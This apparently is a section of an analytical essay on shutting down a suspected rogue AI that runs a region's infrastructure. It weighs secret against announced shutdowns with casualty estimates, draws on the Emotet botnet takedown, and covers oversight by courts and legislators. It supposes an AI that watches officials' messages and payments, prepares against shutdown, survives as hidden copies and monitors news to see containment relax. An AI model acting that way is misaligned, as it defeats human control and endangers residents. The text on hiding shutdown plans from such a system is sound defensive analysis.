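After one alarm, secrecy saves only about 200 more people than an announcement, a difference far too small to rely on when every input is a guess. After two alarms, secrecy saves about 41,000 more people than an announcement.

A failed shutdown matters only if the system is rogue, in which case each percentage-point drop in the chance of success leads to 6,000 more deaths on average. To give a warning that would save 3,000 people, officials should therefore accept a drop of up to 28 points after one alarm, but only about two points after two alarms.

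The plan also has to stay secret. If it leaks, the system can prepare for it while hospitals remain unprepared, which combines the worst features of announcing the plan and keeping it secret. After one alarm, a 6% chance of a leak is enough to make an announcement better. After two alarms, secrecy remains better unless a leak is almost certain.

Officials could also prepare without announcing anything, for example by quietly delivering batteries and fuel. If this halved the deaths from a secret shutdown to 2,000 and lowered its chance of working only to 75%, quiet preparation would be the best option at any level of suspicion between 0.8% and about 6.7%. An open announcement would then no longer be best at any level.

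Every death counts equally in this calculation, but some people would die in a secret shutdown because officials chose not to warn them. Officials who would accept those 3,000 extra deaths only if secrecy saved at least five people for each one would prefer to announce the shutdown until they put the probability that the system was rogue at about 8%.

### Keeping a plan from the system

Security staff face a similar choice when they find human intruders in a network. CISA (2020), the US cybersecurity agency, lists common mistakes in a summary of joint advice on such incidents. Repairing affected machines too early may alert the intruder, who may then change tactics. If defenders block the intruder's servers, they may lose sight of what the intruder is doing. Resetting passwords may not help, because the intruder probably has several. These are reasons not to take away the regional system's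 permissions one by one. CISA also warns against losing log data, so officials should copy the system's records before they act.

Gradual action has advantages too. Gruetzemacher borrows stepwise escalation from nuclear strategy, where each step shows resolve and leaves the opponent a way to back down. Officials can stop as soon as a mild step works or they find an innocent explanation. But each step may also alert the system to the plan. If a plan has five steps and each has a 10% chance of alerting the system, there is a 41% chance that at least one does. Using the figures above, this lowers the shutdown's chance of success from 80% to about 68%.

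Simultaneous action avoids this but requires more people. If 200 people know the plan and each has a 0.5% chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak is about 63%. With 30 people it is about 14%. A small group could therefore do the planning and tell most of the crews only on the morning of the action. If the system has copies abroad, officials in several countries would have to act at the same hour. That would be very hard to arrange without prior agreement on who gives the order.

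The planners would have to meet in person, leave their phones elsewhere and write on paper. Even then, the system might infer a lot from records that look harmless. It handles the region's payments, so it could notice 200 engineers cancelling their holidays for the same weekend, or hospitals buying unusual amounts of fuel. It would also be a clue if officials suddenly stopped sending ordinary emails, so they should keep writing about routine business such as the summer budget.

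The safest preparations are those the authority would make regardless of suspicion. If it holds a monthly drill in which crews run a district by hand, a real suspension can begin as one of those drills. A system that expected one drill in twelve to be real would put the risk at about 8%, below even the 20% limit in the table of stakes. If the authority held drills only when it was suspicious, each drill would warn the system. The drills have to start before a crisis, since a first drill during one will not look routine.

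Disguising a shutdown as a drill works only once, because any system that officials restart afterward has reason to distrust the next drill and perhaps their other assurances.

### The Emotet takedown

Police have already surprised a large criminal computer system. Emotet was malicious software that spread through email attachments and turned infected computers into a botnet, a network that criminals could control remotely. Its operators sold access to other gangs. The FBI agent Blair Newman (2021), in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, put the number of infected computers worldwide at about 1.6 million.

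The operation against the Emotet malware took two years to plan, according to ZDNet's *Emotet*. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of the malware's infrastructure, which included several hundred servers around the world (Eurojust, *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). A security researcher who took part said they had also found and taken all of the gang's backups, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*.

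The police acted through what looked like a routine update. Infected computers contacted Emotet's servers about every 15 minutes and downloaded updates from them. Foreign police replaced one of the files on a server with their own, and the computers fetched it during an update the criminals had already programmed. The new file changed the encryption keys and replaced the criminals' list of servers with a list that the police controlled, so the gang could no longer give those computers orders.

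The file reached computers slowly. Newman reported that about 2,000 machines in the United States had received it by 19 February, more than three weeks after the operation began, and that thousands of others had not. The file also did not remove other malicious software that Emotet had already installed. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* adds that the FBI notified authorities in more than 50 countries about compromised addresses.

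A surprise police takedown in January 2021 stopped the Emotet botnet for almost ten months. Police also removed the malware from infected computers in April, but it returned in November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) explains that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing Emotet on machines it had already infected. A rogue AI might return in the same way if officials removed every copy they knew about but missed another system that could reinstall it.

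Emotet shows that several governments can keep a complicated plan quiet and carry it out together. But the regional case would be much harder:

- Nobody depended on Emotet for water or medicine, so switching it off was unlikely to kill anyone.
- The police knew that Emotet was criminal, while officials in the region have a suspicion of perhaps 24%.
- Emotet's human operators didn't run the police's payroll or handle their messages.
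- An infected computer that missed the update was mostly just a computer waiting for orders. A copy of a capable AI that crews failed to reach could act by itself.

A disguised update would also be less reliable against a system that can examine its own software. The parts of the operation worth copying are its long preparation, shared starting time and attention to backups.

### What the public should know

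Secrecy can prevent deterrence. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but hasn't yet told anyone about it, so it deters nobody. Long (2016) uses the film to explain why deterrence may inevitably fail when states hide their military capabilities. If the regional authority has a reliable way to shut the system down and keeps it secret, the system may strike because it predicts that it can win.

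Revealing a capability may let the other side defeat it. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it isn't unique and the adversary may be unable to counter it. By this test, the authority should publicise its hand-operated valves, since the system can't turn a handwheel even if it knows about it. The authority should hide the date of any operation, the route into the data centre and the names of the crews. It should also be careful about disclosing the exact evidence that would trigger a shutdown, since a system can learn to avoid a published trigger.

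Residents can get much of the benefit of a warning without learning that a shutdown is planned. The authority could advise every household to keep a few days of medicine and water, as many governments already do for storms. Once a shutdown begins, secrecy matters much less, so crews should immediately knock on doors and sound sirens.

A secret shutdown still denies residents the chance to refuse it. They could vote in advance on whether officials may ever act without notice and how much evidence that would require, ideally before the system is powerful enough to campaign on the question. Residents who had agreed to such a rule would have much less reason to feel betrayed than those who first learned of it when the shutdown cut off their electricity.

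### Secrecy against accountability

Courts can review an operation without revealing it. In the Emotet case, American officials had obtained three warrants before Newman applied for a fourth in February 2021. It was for 14 days and didn't allow officers to collect the content of anyone's communications. Because foreign police had planted the file, Newman wasn't sure that the FBI needed the warrant, but applied out of caution. The standard warrant form allows a judge to delay notice to the people affected, normally for up to 30 days, if immediate notice could do harm.

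This is a good model for the regional authority, with some changes. Newman swore the affidavit before the judge by telephone, which would be reckless if the suspected system ran the telephone network or the court's files. The judge would have to meet officials in person and keep the order on paper. Normally, only the government takes part in a warrant hearing. When thousands of lives are at stake, the judge should appoint a lawyer with security clearance to argue for the residents, including those who need the system to keep running.

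Legislators also need to know, but telling a whole parliament would be almost the same as announcing the plan publicly. A few members from different parties could hear the evidence before a shutdown and have the power to object. They might be wrong or afraid to object, but they would make it harder for a minister to use a shutdown for political ends.

Secrecy can also make the decision worse. Schelling points out that a decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room and which studies are finished, and that the need for secrecy limits how much a government can prepare. A secret meeting could leave out a retired engineer who remembers the district's old cables and might quickly explain the deaths.

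Officials should consult widely while their suspicion is low and consult fewer people if it rises. Suppose that asking more people would reveal half of the innocent explanations before a secret shutdown, without ever clearing a rogue system by mistake. By the earlier figures, this would save about 2,000 lives on average after one alarm, enough to justify a fall of about 18 percentage points in the shutdown's chance of working. After two alarms, it would save about 1,500, enough to justify a fall of only one point. Consulting widely at first is also practical, because questions about cables, heat and bankrupt suppliers sound like an ordinary investigation into deaths.

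After a shutdown, the authority should have to meet a fixed deadline for publishing its evidence, the court's order and the number of people who died, even if the system turns out not to have been rogue. The authority may have good reason to withhold some details, such as where it is still looking for copies. Gruetzemacher warns that a dormant copy might monitor the news for signs that officials were relaxing containment. But a government could use that danger as an excuse to hide a deadly mistake forever, so the court should decide what stays secret and review the decision every few months.
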